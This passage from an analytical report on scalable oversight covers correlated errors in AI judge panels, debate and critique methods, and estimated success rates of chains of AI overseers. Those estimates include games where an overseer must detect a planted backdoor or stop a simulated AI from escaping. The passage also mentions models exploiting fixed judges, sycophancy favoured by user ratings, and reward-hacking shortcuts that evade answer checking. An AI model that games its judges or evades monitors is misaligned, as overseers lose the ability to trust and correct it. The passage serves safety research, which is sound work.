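independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 among panels that used the same model repeatedly. At 0.7, nine judges are worth only 1.4 independent ones. Panels of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict.

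The errors also often lean toward accepting wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the mistakes made by the best small AI judges were of this kind. Training a model against such judges rewards it for convincing errors.

Using varied judges can still help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied AI judges from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model. In the panels of copies, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs.

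### The methods and the five failures

Most of the research concerns the competence limit. The table gives the evidence on each failure. It groups amplification with recursive reward modelling because both divide a task into parts.

| Failure | Debate | Dividing the task | AI critiques | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Carro and colleagues found that voting after a debate worked better than a single judge | Christiano and colleagues tested no human judges | Labelers found more flaws in about the same time; nobody measured late-session errors | In theory, random mistakes can partly cancel out |
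| Differences too small to see | A debater can point to the one step in dispute; no direct test on near-identical work | Smaller questions may expose a difference; no direct test | Labelers' largest gain was in minor flaws | No direct test |
| Competence limit | Small gains for people; Kenton and colleagues kept accuracy high in mathematics with an AI judge | Success on artificial problems only | Labelers found more major and critical flaws | Depends on what the student already knows and how the teacher errs |
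| Correlated traits | Helps only if a debater can win by raising the trait | Leike and colleagues suggest a search for missing criteria, without a test | May reveal a trait; no test with traits outside the instructions | The student may copy the trait |
| Moving tastes | No direct test | No direct test | No direct test | No direct test |

Debate gives a system little reason to report traits that nobody is checking for. Kenton and colleagues rewarded critics for convincing the judge that a final answer was wrong, so a critic gained nothing by pointing out flattery in a correct solution. Developers could ask the judge to assess the whole solution instead, but critics would have more chances to win with trivial complaints. The most direct remedy is to have an AI system search for traits that the criteria miss, though people must still decide whether those traits are bad.

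None of the methods was designed to handle changes in people's tastes. An AI judge that developers never update, such as the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, keeps the standard constant. But a model can learn to exploit a judge that doesn't change, as the Pong program did. Updating the judge with new human ratings can close such loopholes, but the updated judge will also reflect any change in people's tastes. Developers could keep the old judge for comparison, or ask people to re-rate old answers, and investigate when the old and new judgments diverge.

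### Chains of overseers

Recursive reward modelling implies a chain in which people help train one model, that model helps judge the next, and so on. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for AI development to proceed by using the previous generation of model as a judge. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that an AI overseer may have hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may exploit it.

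Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would succeed. They had models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They measured strength with chess-style Elo ratings, under which a player rated 400 points below another is expected to win about 9% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a final opponent 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer, using the best number of links for each game.

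| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, stronger models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge. The estimates come from older models told to deceive, not from models that had learned to do so. Engels and colleagues also measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect style.

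More links make each step easier but add another chance of failure. In Engels and colleagues' model, an overseer with a lead of $a$ points in a game wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-a/400}}$$

Suppose the game gives overseers a 400-point lead over opponents of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game for both sides. If the final opponent is 400 points stronger, a single overseer has no lead and wins half the time. With two links, each overseer faces an opponent only 200 points stronger and keeps a 200-point lead.

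| Links | Chance that each link succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 5 | 86% | 48% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% |

Two links are best here. If the game gave overseers no advantage when both sides were equally able, a single link would be best, with a 9% chance of success.

If each of five links succeeds independently 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each link would need to succeed 97.9% of the time. But links in a real chain may not be independent. If there is a 10% chance that all five share one weakness, and they have no other faults, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. When it fails, every overseer misses the same thing, so none can warn about the others.

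Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate or shrink along the chain. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let $b_n$ be a judge's bias in generation $n$, such as the extra points it gives for flattery. If the next judge inherits a share $\lambda$ of that bias and its own training adds $u$, then

$$b_{n+1} = \lambda b_n + u$$

If the first generation of judges has a bias of 1 point, and each later generation inherits half of the previous bias and adds 1 more point, the bias levels off at 2 points. If each generation instead inherits 120% of the previous bias, the bias grows from 1 point to 2.2, 3.6, 5.4 and then 7.4 by the fifth generation. Selection could push the inherited fraction, $\lambda$, above 1, because a model trained for a judge's approval may exaggerate whatever the judge overrates.

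To measure $\lambda$, researchers would have to follow a particular bias through several generations of judges, which single-step trials can't do. Developers can lower $\lambda$ by adding information that doesn't depend on the previous judge, such as fresh expert assessments. Wolf and colleagues' results improved over four rounds partly because the same large reward model supplied new comparisons in each round. Reference data similarly counteracts lock-in when image models retrain on their own output.

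### Replacing judgement with tests, proofs and outcomes

Corn breeders made progress once they replaced shows with yield trials, and AI developers can sometimes replace judges with direct tests too. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, checking final answers produced better mathematics than any AI judge did. A test suite can reject faulty programs, and a proof checker can reject invalid proofs, however persuasive they look.

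Measured outcomes can also show how poor expert judgement is. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to different users at random and compares the results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight such tests. Nobody got the six right needed to win a prize, and the average was 2.3. Another 15 experienced practitioners judged 50 tests and also did no better than chance. Their most confident answers were right only 49.3% of the time, so confidence didn't indicate accuracy, unlike in Carro and colleagues' debates. A panel of such experts would add little, and running the test is the only dependable way to find out which version does better.

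Developers can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI measured users' reactions to its GPT-4o update, and the results favoured a sycophantic model. Soubki and colleagues rewarded only correct arithmetic but produced models that followed wrong suggestions.

Checking only the final answer can also reward poor reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that find an answer by bisection, repeatedly halving a range of numbers, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is valid, so checking for mistakes doesn't reveal the shortcut. When three AI judges looked for such shortcuts in the same 300 solutions, two flagged about 26% and the third flagged 46%. Judges also missed shortcuts in problems that were too hard for them, so checking the method is limited by the judge's competence, a limit that answer checking was supposed to avoid.

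When outcomes are slow or expensive to measure, developers could check the judges by measuring outcomes for a sample of products instead of all of them. Suppose a hospital thoroughly tests 60 dosing programs chosen at random from those its reviewers approved, and finds no faults. If 5% or more of the approved programs were faulty, the chance of finding none in the sample would be less than 5%. The hospital would have to repeat the audit for each generation, because programs selected for passing review may fail in new ways.
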